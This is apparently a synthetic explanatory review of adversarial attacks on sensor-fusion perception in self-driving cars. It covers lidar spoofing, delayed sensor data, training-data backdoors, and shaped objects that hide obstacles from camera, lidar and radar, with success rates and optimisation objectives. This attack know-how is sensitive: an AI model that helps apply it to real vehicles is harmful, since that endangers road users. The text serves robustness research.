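| EPNet | deep | still vulnerable | nearly 100% attackable |
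| Baidu Apollo | late | not reported | emergency braking in one simulation |

In the two columns of results, the figures for isolated points are success rates per attempt, while a car counts as "attackable" if at least one of many attempts succeeded. If each of 100 combinations had an independent 5% chance of working, 99.4% of cars would count as attackable even though a single attempt would usually fail. Real combinations are not independent, but "nearly 100%" still should not be read as the chance that one attack on the road succeeds.

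Other results suggest that an attacker would not need much luck. The share of attackable cars rose little beyond 60 false points, and the minimum needed averaged fewer than 20 for nearly all the detectors. Success generally rose with the distance between the false points and the real car. It was low when they were very close, because the detector then merged them into one object.

Hiding the real car was harder. At 35 metres, with a suitable position, the attack hid about half of the cars from every detector except EPNet.

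Fusion still made attacks somewhat harder. To fool a lidar-only detector, the attacker can put false points in empty space. To fool most of the fusion networks, the attacker needs a real car in view and has to line the points up with it. But such cars are always appearing in traffic, and an attacker in the same lane is often already lined up with one. Most of the false objects also passed the spoofing defences that Hallyburton and colleagues tested.

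### From a false detection to a driving decision

A tracker follows objects from frame to frame and can discard a detection that appears only once or jumps implausibly. Hallyburton and colleagues tested whether an attacker could avoid this by moving the false points gradually. They used Frustum PointNets with a Kalman filter, which predicts where each object will appear next and rejects detections too far from the prediction.

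In a simulated encounter at a junction, the attacker placed ten clusters over two seconds so that a car 35 metres away seemed to accelerate towards the victim. The tracker accepted eight of them and predicted a collision in just over a second. In a motorway example, five clusters in one second made the car ahead appear to pull away while it kept a constant distance, which would cause adaptive cruise control to speed up.

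The only late-fusion system in the study, Baidu Apollo, ran in a simulator. When false points appeared in front of a real car, Apollo detected a new nearby object and braked hard, although the camera's detector kept detecting the real car. Hallyburton and colleagues edited recorded sensor data, ran Apollo on it and then replayed its commands, so the attack was not live. Cheng and colleagues attribute the attack's success to Apollo weighting lidar results more heavily. A late-fusion system with different weights might not have braked.

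Hallyburton and colleagues also built a spoofer and aimed it over the roof of a target car at a real lidar. They could move the false points nearer and farther in a controlled way, even while the target car moved. But the spoofer and the victim's lidar stayed still, and they had not demonstrated the laser tracking needed to hit the lidar of a moving vehicle.

The number of fake points an attacker can inject is no longer a serious limit. According to *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of lidar attacks, spoofers can now inject thousands per frame, compared with the 200 that Hallyburton and colleagues assumed.

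### Newer attacks through one sensor

An attacker can also defeat fusion with genuine but outdated sensor data. Shahriar and colleagues delayed the data from one sensor so that the software combined a current camera image with an old lidar scan, or the reverse. The software pairs readings by their timestamps, so an attacker who corrupts the timestamps or the clock can make old data look current. Unlike a laser attack from the roadside, this attack requires access to the vehicle's internal network.

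The effect depended on which sensor Shahriar and colleagues delayed. With a lidar scan one frame late, mAP for cars fell from 88.8 to 30.5 (on a scale of 100) in BEVFusion and from 84.1 to 9.7 in MVXNet, which they class as early fusion. Some of the cars were probably still detected, but in the wrong place. They tested MVXNet on KITTI, which has about ten scans a second, so a one-frame delay would make a vehicle driving at 10 metres per second place a parked car one metre too far ahead. For a car 4.5 metres long, that shift reduces the IoU to 0.64, below the 0.7 that the KITTI benchmark normally requires.

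Delaying the camera by one frame reduced BEVFusion's mAP for cars by only 7.4% and barely affected MVXNet, so fusion largely withstood this attack. But in tracking, a different task, a three-frame camera delay reduced a third network's score on a standard measure of accuracy for cars by 73%.

BEVFusion tolerates an old camera image but not an adversarial patch, much as AVOD coped with mismatched images but not with small adversarial changes. An old image gives the network ordinary features that are slightly wrong, while a patch is optimized to push the features as far as possible in a harmful direction.

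*BadFusion* (2024) studied backdoors, which an attacker plants by tampering with the training data so that the network later misbehaves when its input contains a particular trigger. Earlier backdoors that altered only images failed against camera–lidar fusion because the fusion process left the trigger sparse and inconsistent. As with false lidar points, however, attacks designed with fusion in mind succeeded. The paper's triggers survived the fusion process and made objects disappear or changed the size of their boxes, still without altering the lidar data.

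*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes an attack that uses mirrors to add or remove objects in the lidar scan without trying to match the camera image. The paper argues that a cautious system may brake for a lidar object the camera doesn't show, because the mismatch looks like an ordinary disagreement caused by darkness or an obstructed view. This applies to systems that respond to an object reported by either sensor. Hallyburton and colleagues tested four fusion networks with isolated points, and three mostly rejected them. Such networks might also reject the false objects created by mirrors. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, similarly list spoofing that removes objects from lidar as a possible cause of collision only when lidar dominates the fusion.

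The corresponding camera attack has received less scrutiny. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes posters that look like road surface but make camera-only detectors report a vehicle on an empty road. In digital tests, posters measuring 2 by 4 metres and placed 7 to 10 metres ahead succeeded 37% to 63% of the time, depending on the detector. Two of the six detectors were versions of BEVFormer, the network that resisted Cheng and colleagues' road patch, so resistance to a hiding attack from the road does not imply resistance to a creation attack.

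They did not test fusion. Lidar would record a flat road where the camera's detector reports a vehicle, so a system that requires both sensors to confirm an object should reject the vehicle. A deep-fusion network has no such rule, and its response is harder to predict. AVOD rejected most isolated lidar points without a matching image, but that does not show it would reject a convincing image without matching lidar points.

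## Attacks that deceive several sensors at once

When an attack changes only one sensor's data, the other sensor's data still contains evidence against it. An object whose shape is computed for the attack can remove that evidence too, because the camera and the lidar observe the same surface. The object's shape determines where laser pulses reflect, and so where the lidar points lie. It also determines the object's outline and shading in the image, while surface colour determines the rest of its appearance. Changing the shape therefore alters both sensors' data consistently.

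Cao and colleagues chose a shaped object for this reason, and because a separate sticker and laser would have cost more and needed precise timing.

### One calculation for two detectors

The calculation starts from a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, whose surface is a mesh of small triangles. A computer moves the corners of the triangles slightly, draws the altered object into a recorded camera image, works out where the lidar's pulses would hit it, and runs both detectors. It then repeats this to solve, in simplified form,

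minimise over S′: average over t of [ s_C(t(S′)) + s_L(t(S′)) ] + λ · R(S′)  subject to |S′ − S| ≤ ε

S is the original shape, S′ is the altered one, and s_C and s_L are the confidence scores that the camera and lidar detectors give the object. Each t is a shift or rotation, so averaging over t favours shapes that work from many positions. R penalises rough surfaces, λ sets the weight of that penalty, and ε limits how far any corner may move along each axis.

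If a network outputs one fused score, that score replaces the sum. Late fusion has no such score, and its hand-written rules are hard to optimise against, so Cao and colleagues lower the two detectors' scores separately. If neither detector lists the object, no rule for combining the lists can restore it. The attack therefore works even against a system that accepts a detection from either sensor alone.

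Choosing which way to move each corner requires knowing how a small change in shape would change the scores. This is hard to calculate for many lidar networks because they divide space into cells and count the points in each one. A small movement of a point usually leaves the counts unchanged, but when the point crosses a boundary, two counts jump. Cao and colleagues replaced this step with a smooth function that rises steeply near the boundary. Linear interpolation would also have been smooth but much less accurate. In one of their examples, it gives 0.504 for a point inside the cell, where the correct value is 1.

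With this approximation, the method hid a traffic cone from both of Apollo's detectors in all 100 test scenes. A genetic algorithm, which tries many variations and keeps the best without using gradients, succeeded 9% of the time. Random dents of about the same average size hid the cone 8% of the time, so accidental damage will rarely hide a cone from both detectors.

### A traffic cone that both detectors miss

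Cao and colleagues attacked the late-fusion designs of Baidu Apollo and Autoware, using four pairings of two lidar networks with two camera networks. The objects were a traffic cone one metre high, a bench and a child's toy car, each placed 7 metres ahead, which is roughly the braking distance at 25 miles per hour. They counted a success only when both detectors missed the object. Four kinds of test gave these results:

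| Test | Ordinary object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| Objects drawn into 100 KITTI scenes | detected in every scene | missed by both detectors in 91% to 100% of scenes |
| Full-size printed cube, real lidar on a car | detected in 84 of 99 frames | detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Printed cone at about one-seventh scale, real camera and lidar | detected at 19 of 20 positions | missed by both at 18 of 20 positions |
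| Apollo driving at 30 km/h in a simulator | no collisions in 100 runs | collisions in all 100 runs |

The attacks hid the cone and the bench every time, and hid the toy car, the hardest object to hide, 91% to 97% of the time. They moved each corner by at most 2 centimetres along each axis. With that limit halved, they still hid the cone in 93% of scenes, and with a limit of half a centimetre they hid it in 76%.

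None of the four tests combined a full-size object, both real sensors and a moving car. In the full-size test, Cao and colleagues evaluated only the lidar detector, because they lost access to the vehicle before they could test the camera. In the scale-model test, the cone stood at the equivalent of 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors, too close for a car at normal speed to stop in time. The evidence that the cone stays hidden during an approach is digital, with an average success rate of over 95% at distances from 5 to 35 metres.

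The 100 simulated collisions also provide less evidence than 100 varied tests would, because every run used the same cone on the same single-lane road and differed only through small random variations in the simulator. But according to the logs, both detectors had already missed the cone in every frame before fusion took place, so the crashes were not the result of a poor fusion rule.

For these systems, the results contradict the claim that fusion defeats any physical attack, though the evidence comes only from printed models and a simulator. The attacker needs to know the detectors, but not always exactly, since shapes computed for one pairing hid the toy car from the others about 75% of the time. Cao and colleagues could not test commercial systems. According to their project page, they had notified 31 companies by May 2021, and 19 had replied, mostly to say that they were still investigating.

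### Which sensor lets the attack into a deep-fusion network

Cao and colleagues left the study of networks that combine features to later work. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021), Tu, Li and colleagues attacked one such network, MMF, which projects image features into three-dimensional space and joins them to lidar features. They optimised the shape and colours of an object that sits on a car's roof and is meant to hide the car.

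They computed one object for each of two datasets and tested it digitally on every vehicle in turn, 12,284 in KITTI and 77,818 in XENITH, a collection from North American cities. An attack succeeded if the network lost the vehicle or reported at least one new false object. The results on XENITH were:

| Detector | Object optimised against | Vehicle missed | False object reported | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
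| Lidar only | lidar | 23.80% | 10.70% | 32.60% |
| Fusion | nothing (random shape and colour) | 5.06% | 4.15% | 9.17% |
| Fusion | lidar | 9.52% | 6.21% | 15.33% |
| Fusion | image | 42.81% | 10.78% | 49.59% |
| Fusion | both | 43.15% | 11.77% | 49.76% |

Fusion more than halved the success rate of the lidar attack, from 32.60% to 15.33%. A random object already succeeded 9.17% of the time, so optimising it against the lidar branch added only about six percentage points. But adding the camera also gave the network an image branch to attack, and an object optimised against that branch succeeded 49.59% of the time, more often than the lidar attack had without fusion.

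The KITTI results are less damaging to fusion. The lidar-only detector failed 33.23% of the time. The fusion network failed 10.11% of the time when the object targeted lidar, 28.43% when it targeted the image, and 34.68% when it targeted both. The best attack therefore worked about equally well against either detector. Evidence that the camera made the system easier to attack comes only from XENITH, but the camera did not make the best attack appreciably harder on either dataset.

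Tu and colleagues optimised the object against the image branch alone, but they also added it to the lidar scan. Both sensors recorded something on the roof, so this is a joint attack with an object tailored to one sensor. Tailoring it to lidar as well gained 0.2 points on XENITH and about six on KITTI. An attacker who can mislead the image branch may need to do little about the lidar beyond using a physical object.

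Some of the false objects appeared far behind the car carrying the adversarial object on its roof. A lidar point just past the edge of the rooftop object in the image may belong to something 50 metres further away. If the two sensors are misaligned by a few pixels, the network attaches the corrupted image feature to that distant point. Tu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to image features that each draw on an area larger than one pixel, and to the lidar taking time to complete a sweep while the camera captures the scene in an instant. Because part of the problem is geometric, adversarial training corrected the missed vehicles much better than the false objects.

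The attack also succeeded much more often when the object was computed for the target dataset. An object computed on KITTI succeeded 16.88% of the time on XENITH, and one computed on XENITH succeeded 18.22% of the time on KITTI. Both rates are about twice that of a random object.

### Cascaded and deep fusion under the same kind of attack

Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, put a similar rooftop object on cars in KITTI and compared two networks that Hallyburton and colleagues also attacked, Frustum PointNets and EPNet. The figures are the share of previously detected cars that each network lost:

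| Object on the roof | Frustum PointNets (cascaded) | EPNet (deep) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey sphere | 24.39% | 5.45% |
| Optimised against lidar | 34.24% | 5.91% |
| Optimised against the image | 42.8% | 48.64% |
| Optimised against both | 55.60% | 63.19% |

The plain sphere was an unoptimised control, but Frustum PointNets still lost almost a quarter of the cars that carried it, so optimisation cannot explain all the losses in the cascaded results. The network's lidar stage was trained on narrow frustums containing little besides a car, so any unfamiliar object on the roof disturbed it. A car counted as lost if no box reached an intersection over union of 0.7. Because the network treats every frustum as containing a car, many of the lost cars still had a box, but it was the wrong size or in the wrong place.

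The lidar attack barely affected EPNet, hiding only 0.46 percentage points more cars than the sphere did. Abdelfattah and colleagues suggest that EPNet's image features compensate, and that it produces so many candidate boxes for each car that suppressing them all is hard. The second explanation fits Hallyburton and colleagues' finding that EPNet readily reported false cars, since a network that proposes objects freely is also easy to trick into reporting one that isn't there. The image attack still hid nearly half the cars from EPNet.

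The two designs also differ in how the attack routes combine. Frustum PointNets is a cascaded system, so the attacker succeeds if either stage fails. If the stages failed independently, rates of 34.24% and 42.8% would combine to 1 − 0.6576 × 0.572, or about 62%. The measured 55.60% is slightly lower, so the joint attack seems to gain little beyond having two stages to attack. The same calculation for EPNet gives about 52%, well below the measured 63.19%, so changing shape and colour together had more effect than the separate results would suggest. This does not prove an interaction between the sensors, because the image attack on EPNet used a fixed sphere, while the joint attack could also change the object's shape, which alters the image.

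These results do not show which design is more robust, because the adversarial objects differed in size. The object for EPNet could be up to 120 centimetres long and wide and 80 high, while the one for Frustum PointNets had to fit in an 80-centimetre cube, which has less than half the volume. The size difference alone might explain the eight-point difference in the joint attack. Both networks were more vulnerable through the image than through lidar, a finding that does not depend on comparing them and that agrees with Tu and colleagues' results for MMF. However, neither group built a physical object, and cameras reproduce colours less exactly than a rendering program does.

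### Adding radar

Cao and colleagues found ten fusion designs at leading conferences from 2017 to 2019, none of which used radar. They expected radar to make a joint attack harder but not impossible, since an object's shape also affects radar echoes. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, using objects that affect camera, lidar and radar together.

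A radar reports a car when the car's echo is stronger than a threshold set from the background noise. An attacker can hide the car by weakening its echo below that threshold, using a surface that reflects part of the signal away from the receiver. Lowering the threshold would counter this, but the radar would then report more false objects from trees, buildings and lamp posts. Earlier attacks transmitted false radar signals, some of which had to be synchronized with the victim's radar to within a nanosecond. Zhu and colleagues' objects transmit nothing, so they need no such timing.

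A test car carrying lidar, a camera and radar drove towards another car, from 30 metres away to 5, in two scenes. Without the attack, the three sensors detected the car ahead in 97%, 99% and 100% of 343 frames, respectively. With the attack, they detected it in 4%, 7% and 0% of 351 frames. All three missed it in 90% of frames, so even a rule that accepts a detection by any one sensor would have failed in those frames.

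The few detections came late. No sensor detected the car in any frame beyond 15 metres, and at least one detected it in 24% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A tracker may also discard such isolated detections. When Zhu and colleagues fed the detections into Apollo's planner, the vehicle stopped 8 metres short of the other car without the attack but hit it under attack.

This is stronger physical evidence than the printed cone, because it comes from full-size objects, real sensors of all three kinds and a moving vehicle. Varying the test car's speed from 5 to 20 miles per hour made little difference. But the attacker knew the detectors, chose the two scenes and prepared for them, and the collision was simulated.

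Zhu and colleagues also tested radar's contribution on 100 KITTI scenes with simulated radar, comparing their attack on all three sensors with a rooftop object designed to deceive only camera and lidar. With the rooftop object, the camera detected the car in 1% of scenes, lidar in 51% and radar in all of them, so the attack never succeeds if detection by any one sensor is enough. The attack designed for all three sensors succeeded in 94% of scenes. Radar therefore gave very little protection against an attack designed to deceive it too, much as fusion stopped isolated lidar points but not points placed in line with a real car.

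These results are for late fusion. Zhu and colleagues also adapted the attack to six deep-fusion and cascaded networks with various combinations of sensors. All six detected every target car before the attack, and between none and 10% after it. The network that used all three sensors detected 10%, only slightly more than the 8% detected by BEVFusion, which used camera and lidar.

### Searching without access to the network

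All the attacks so far in this section assume white-box access. *Agent-OBJ* describes a black-box attack that uses only the detectors' output boxes and scores. Without gradients, adjusting a mesh corner by corner would take too many attempts, so a language model edits a short text description of a pedestrian instead, for example by adding a bag or changing the clothing. A generator turns the text into a three-dimensional figure. A program then adds the figure to the camera images and the lidar scan and passes the resulting scores back to the language model, which proposes the next edit. The search keeps an edit only if it improves the attack.

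The search minimizes the same sum as Cao and colleagues', except that each detector contributes max(s − θ, 0), where s is its score and θ its detection threshold. Once a detector misses the figure, lowering its score further brings no gain, so the search works on lowering the score of the detector that still finds it. Other terms keep the figure similar to real pedestrians and the attack effective from four angles.

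The test used two detectors. One was MambaFusion, which combines camera and lidar, and the other was YOLOv10x, which uses only the camera. The figures stood 5 to 15 metres ahead in ten nuScenes scenes, with five frames from each, and every search could query the detectors 800 times. The detectors missed the following shares:

| How the figure was made | Camera detector | Fusion detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
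| No optimisation | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Random edits | 14.1% | 35% | 13.9% |
| Search against the camera detector | 78% | 23% | 20.3% |
| Search against the fusion detector | 15% | 87% | 13.7% |
| Search against both | 68% | 96% | 64% |

Black-box search clearly worked in this simulation, since its 96% success rate is far above the 35% that random edits achieved. But the fusion detector already missed a fifth of the figures before any attack, four times as many as the camera detector. One reason may be that a detection counted only if its intersection over union with the true box exceeded 0.5 in three dimensions. For a pedestrian 0.6 metres wide, an otherwise perfect box fails this test if it lies 0.2 metres to one side. Some of the recorded misses may therefore be pedestrians that the detector found but placed slightly wrong, an error most planners could tolerate.

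The 64% rate for "both" is the share of cases in which the fusion network and a separate camera network failed together. It doesn't show whether a detector using only lidar would have detected the figure. It does suggest that a separate camera detector could help, because if a detection by either network were enough, the attack's success would fall from 96% to 64%. Figures computed against the camera detector alone raised the fusion detector's misses only from 20% to 23%, so the two networks did not share the same weaknesses.

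Ten scenes is a small sample, and one result in the table suggests that chance affected the rates. The search against both detectors fooled the fusion detector 96% of the time, compared with 87% for the search against that detector alone, even though fooling both should be harder. *Agent-OBJ* also reports that BEVFusion missed 98.7% of the same generated pedestrians without any further changes to them. It is unclear how many of those misses the attack caused, because we don't know how often BEVFusion misses ordinary generated pedestrians.

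### Two false signals in the same place

An attacker could also send each sensor its own false signal, with no real object present. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes projecting an infrared pattern that the camera records as a pedestrian or a car, and injecting matching points into the lidar. The two signals have to agree in position, so the attacker calculates where the false points would appear in the camera image and aims the projection at those pixels.

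They simulated the outcome by editing KITTI data. In each of 400 scenes, they pasted an image patch of a car or pedestrian into the photograph and a cluster of points from such an object into the lidar scan, 20 to 40 metres ahead. With confidence above 0.5, the detector detected 176 of 200 false cars and 166 of 200 false pedestrians, or 85.5% overall.

Khan and Hasan present this as evidence that agreement between sensors deceives fusion. They describe an early-fusion pipeline, which attaches image features to every lidar point before detection. But the only detector they name is a pre-trained PointPillars, which normally takes only lidar points as input. Zhu and colleagues used it as their lidar detector, and Hallyburton and colleagues tested it as a lidar-only network. If the model in this experiment worked as usual, it never received the image patch, so the patch could not have affected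 the result.

Khan and Hasan do not report three runs that would have settled the matter: the false points without the patch, the patch without the points, and both together but misaligned. Without those results, the 85.5% may simply be the rate at which a lidar detector, working as designed, recognises lidar points that came from real cars and pedestrians.

The idea behind the attack does not depend on this experiment. If both sensors deliver data that match a real pedestrian, a system with only those two sensors has no intact source to correct them. Khan and Hasan have not built equipment to produce such data from the roadside, and it is unclear whether anyone could. The attacker would need a good estimate of how the victim's sensors are mounted, and would have to get both signals to the car within the same fusion cycle and continually re-aim them as the car moved.

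## Measurements of how much a fusion network relies on each sensor

A deep-fusion network receives data from every sensor but may rely on some more than others. AVOD usually placed its bounding boxes where the lidar showed cars, even when the camera image came from a different street. Yet Park and colleagues hid cars from AVOD by changing only the camera image. To explain both results, we need to know how researchers measure a network's reliance on each sensor and why training makes that reliance uneven.

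### Ways to measure reliance

The most direct method is to remove one input and measure how much accuracy the network loses. *Perceptual Score* (2021) defines a network's reliance on a modality as this loss, normalised. It removes the modality's information by shuffling its data between examples, so that each camera image, for instance, is realistic but belongs to the wrong scene. A black image would also remove the camera's information, but it would be unlike anything in the training data. A score near zero means the network does about as well without the modality, and a negative score means the modality was reducing its accuracy.

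*SHAPE* (2022) points out that this score measures only what a modality adds when all the others are present. Suppose a network is right 80% of the time with camera and lidar, 80% with either one alone, and 10% with neither. Removing either sensor doesn't lower accuracy, so both score zero, even though the network needs at least one of them. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, instead averages what a sensor adds over every order in which the sensors could be added. In this example, each sensor's Shapley value is 35 percentage points. A low removal score can therefore mean either that the network ignores the sensor or that the other sensor can fully replace it, and the network has redundancy only in the second case.

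In their experiment with mismatched pairs, Park and colleagues also swapped inputs between scenes, but they checked AVOD's boxes against the lidar scan. Only 19% of the boxes matched no real object in that scan. This figure may understate how much AVOD relies on the image, because KITTI's streets look alike and a photograph of the wrong street often shows a car in roughly the right place.

Cheng and colleagues measured reliance by adding noise to an input instead of removing it. They replaced randomly chosen pixels with random values, or moved randomly chosen lidar points to random positions, and ran fusion networks on a small part of the nuScenes dataset. Noise in the lidar data reduced performance considerably more than noise in the camera images. They concluded that the camera contributes less and that an attack through it might be hard. They then defeated all six fusion networks with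 patches inserted digitally into the camera images.

These tests need a trained network. To follow reliance during training, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, compare gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight. Their networks have one branch for each input, and connecting layers that carry information between the branches. For the branch that processes input m₀, they compute

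s(m₁ | m₀) = log [ Σ (‖G′‖² / ‖θ′‖²) ÷ Σ (‖G‖² / ‖θ‖²) ]

where θ are the branch's own weights, θ′ the weights of the layers that bring in information from m₁, G and G′ their gradients, and the sums run over the training steps so far. A high value means that the branch is learning quickly from the other input and slowly from its own. Across many networks, this measure gave much the same picture as removing an input after training.

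Comparing separate detectors shows what each sensor could contribute to a fusion network, but not how much the network relies on it. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same 187,544 labelled objects in nuScenes. Both found 37.8% of the objects, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, only the camera detector found 8.6%, and neither found the remaining 31.2%. The share found only by the camera detector was largest for small objects, at 16.8% of traffic cones and 13.7% of pedestrians, compared with 2.9% of trucks. A fusion network that ignored its camera would miss the objects that only the camera detector found.

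### How one input takes over

When a network trains on two inputs together, the input that reduces the error fastest also weakens the training signal for the other. Suppose a network adds a lidar score a and a camera score b to decide whether something is a pedestrian, and the training loss for a real pedestrian is log(1 + e^−(a+b)). The training signal to each score has size 1 / (1 + e^(a+b)), which is 0.5 at the start, when a and b are zero. If the lidar branch learns to output a = 4 while b is still zero, the signal falls to 0.018, and the camera branch learns from this example about 28 times more slowly than it did at the start.

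Early evidence that extra inputs can make a network less accurate came from video. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) trained networks to recognise human actions in Kinetics, a dataset of 260,000 clips. A network that used only the images was right 72.6% of the time, and one that also used the sound was right 71.4%. Adding optical flow as well, which records how each part of the picture moves, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The larger networks could have matched the image network by giving the extra inputs no weight, but training did not produce that result.

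Their explanation is that the inputs overfit at different rates, meaning that the network starts to memorise its training examples sooner with some inputs than with others. They measure this between two points in training as

OGR = | ΔO / ΔG |

where ΔO is the growth in the gap between training loss and validation loss, and ΔG is the improvement in validation loss. Sound overfitted most and images least, so no single training schedule suited both. Their remedy, Gradient-Blending, gives each input its own classifier and weights each classifier's loss in proportion to G / O², which favours inputs that generalise well. The image classifier received a weight of 0.63, the sound classifier 0.014 and the joint classifier 0.356, and accuracy rose to 74.7%. Good balance in this sense is nowhere near equal weighting.

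Wu and colleagues instead propose that a network comes to rely on whichever input it learns from fastest and then stops learning to use the other, which they call the "greedy learner" hypothesis. They tested networks that recognise hand gestures from colour video and depth video. Replacing the depth information with its average over the training set reduced the colour branch's accuracy by 63%, while replacing the colour information reduced the depth branch's accuracy by 1%.

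In a control experiment, many networks trained on two identical copies of one input still relied mainly on one copy, but neither copy was favored consistently across repeated training runs. When the two inputs differed, networks tended to rely on the same one in each run. One input can therefore dominate even when the two are identical, but differences between them determine which one usually dominates.

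The most extreme case was a set of handwritten digits in which each example had a grey image and a coloured one. Colour predicted the digit almost perfectly in training but poorly in the test. A network trained on the grey images alone scored 99.1%, while networks trained on both scored 45.3% because they had learned to rely on colour and made too little use of the grey images. A fusion network trained mostly in clear weather could similarly learn to rely on a sensor that works well in those conditions and make too little use of one that would still work in bad weather.

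Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, prove that this can happen in a simplified network that adds the features of two one-layer encoders. Early in training, the strength Γ with which an encoder responds to a useful feature grows roughly as

Γ(t+1) ≈ Γ(t) + η · A · Γ(t)^(q−1), with q ≥ 3

where η is the step size and A is roughly constant. Growth is faster than exponential, which magnifies small leads. With q = 3, equal A and small steps, an encoder that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 when one that started at 0.009 has only reached about 0.08. By then the loss has begun to fall, and the slower encoder stays near its starting point until training is almost over.

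The sensor a network learns to rely on for each class depends on the strength of the signal and on the random starting weights, so it is sometimes the sensor with the weaker signal. Two training runs of the same design could therefore produce networks that rely on different sensors, so measuring one network is not enough to characterise the design.

The theorem is weaker than the paper suggests. It guarantees that the losing encoder, used alone, has a test error of at least 1/K with K classes. The paper describes this as almost random guessing, but random guessing would have an error of 1 − 1/K. The theorem also predicts that joint training does no better than the best single input, whereas camera–lidar networks usually do somewhat better than lidar alone. In driving, the losing sensor's encoder seems to learn something, but less than it could.

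### The imbalance inside a driving network

*CCF* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the imbalance between camera and lidar in MV2DFusion, a detector in which each sensor proposes candidate objects and a shared network then refines them. Evaluated separately, the lidar candidates reached an mAP of 67.75 (on a scale of 100) and the camera candidates 18.44. During training, the software matches each real object to its best candidate and trains only the matched candidates to describe an object. An average training example had 9.375 matched candidates from lidar and 0.25 from the camera, a ratio of 37.5 to 1.

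The cause was error in the camera's depth estimates, not poor image recognition. The camera detector's two-dimensional boxes were better than the lidar detector's boxes projected onto the image. But the camera's candidates were off in depth by 1.78 metres on average, so lidar candidates were usually matched instead, and the camera's candidates missed the training that would have improved their position. In rain, the depth error rose to 3.01 metres.

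*Fusion4CA* (2026) gives a similar explanation for BEVFusion: lidar alone is enough for most of the task, so the shared training signal gives the camera branch little guidance.

### Five camera–radar networks

Without lidar, the camera becomes the dominant sensor. Zhou and colleagues tested two object detectors and three depth-estimation networks on nuScenes. They applied eight camera disturbances and three radar disturbances, each at three strengths. The camera disturbances were three ordinary blurs, four motion blurs like those sound waves can cause by shaking a camera's stabiliser, and the distortion from an extra lens held in front of the camera.

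The table gives mAP (higher is better) for the detectors RADIANT and CRN, and mean absolute error (lower is better) for the depth networks. The camera disturbances are at the middle setting and the radar disturbances are at the strongest. RC-PDA has two results in the camera tests, and the table uses the one with the lower error without disturbance.

| Network | Camera test: undisturbed | Vertical blur | Extra lens | Radar test: undisturbed | 70% of points deleted | Depths wrong by 200% | 50% false points added |
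|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (mAP) | 0.363 | 0.272 | 0.276 | 0.380 | 0.370 | 0.365 | 0.372 |
| CRN (mAP) | 0.473 | 0.361 | 0.390 | 0.575 | 0.559 | 0.530 | 0.537 |
| RC-PDA (error) | 0.831 | 1.750 | 1.467 | 0.884 | 0.920 | 1.069 | 0.906 |
| Cam&mmWave (error) | 2.037 | 10.029 | 6.515 | 2.037 | 2.091 | 2.307 | 2.072 |
| DORN (error) | 2.384 | 8.261 | 3.756 | 2.258 | 2.307 | 2.637 | 2.291 |

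Vertical blur reduced CRN's mAP by 24%, and deleting 70% of the radar points reduced it by 3%. Cam&mmWave offers the fairest comparison because it is the only network with the same undisturbed score in both tests. Blur raised its error by 7.99, while the worst radar disturbance raised it by 0.27. The difference is striking because the network estimates depth, which radar measures directly and a camera does not.

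Zhou and colleagues explain that these networks discard many radar returns and give the rest a learned confidence weight, and that some can rely on the camera when radar support is weak. The networks have no comparable filter for bad images. The depth networks use radar distances more directly, which may be why radar disturbances affected them in every test.

The camera probably matters more for detection than the table shows, because Zhou and colleagues altered only the front one of the six camera images. For the detectors, even the strongest camera disturbances were probably little worse than removing one camera.

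The paper describes these disturbances as adversarial attacks, but nobody optimised them against the networks. They are good evidence of which sensor the networks rely on in poor conditions, though much weaker evidence of what an attacker could achieve by choosing where to put each false radar point.

### The most important sensor and the easiest to exploit

A sensor's importance is the accuracy that a network loses without it. Its exploitability is how little an attacker has to change in its data to cause a mistake. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, derive a bound that shows why the two can differ. They consider a classifier that joins the features of two inputs and passes them through one linear layer. For the correct class and its closest rival, each input m has three quantities:

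- the margin ζₘ, which is how clearly that input's features favour the correct class
- the weight cₘ that the classifier gives to this margin
- the sensitivity τₘ, which is the most the margin can change for each unit of change in the input

The correct class leads by c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β, where β is a constant. The smallest change to both inputs that can overturn the decision has a size of at least

(c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / √( (c₁τ₁)² + (c₂τ₂)² )

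If the attacker changes only input 1, the denominator is c₁τ₁. The network is safe as long as the correct class's lead is larger than the most the attacker can reduce it by. Input m contributes cₘζₘ to the lead, and an attacker who changes that input can reduce the lead at a rate of up to cₘτₘ. Both quantities include the weight cₘ, but the input's importance also depends on its margin ζₘ, while its exploitability depends on its sensitivity τₘ.

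Suppose the camera has a weight of 1, a margin of 1 and a sensitivity of 8, while lidar has a weight of 2, a margin of 2 and a sensitivity of 1. With β at zero, the lead is 1 + 4 = 5. Lidar supplies four-fifths of it, so the correct class would still lead by 4 without the camera. But the decision is guaranteed to withstand changes to the camera input only up to size 5/8 = 0.625, compared with 5/2 = 2.5 for lidar. An attack on the camera can do more harm than removing it because the attack can make the camera's output strongly favor the wrong class, while removal only takes away its support for the correct one.

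This fits the results for AVOD and for the networks that Cheng and colleagues tested with noise and then with patches. Tu and colleagues' rooftop objects also did more damage when optimised against the image branch than against lidar.

The input a network relies on most can also be the easiest to attack. On Kinetics-Sounds, a set of video clips with sound, Yang and colleagues' ordinary network was right 64.3% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 48.0% without the images and 23.0% without the sound, so it relied more on the sound. An optimised attack on the images reduced accuracy to 61.6%, while one of the same size on the sound reduced it to 11.0%. Yang and colleagues argue that this is a natural result of training, which leads a network to rely on the input that best separates the classes in clean data, however sensitive that input may be.

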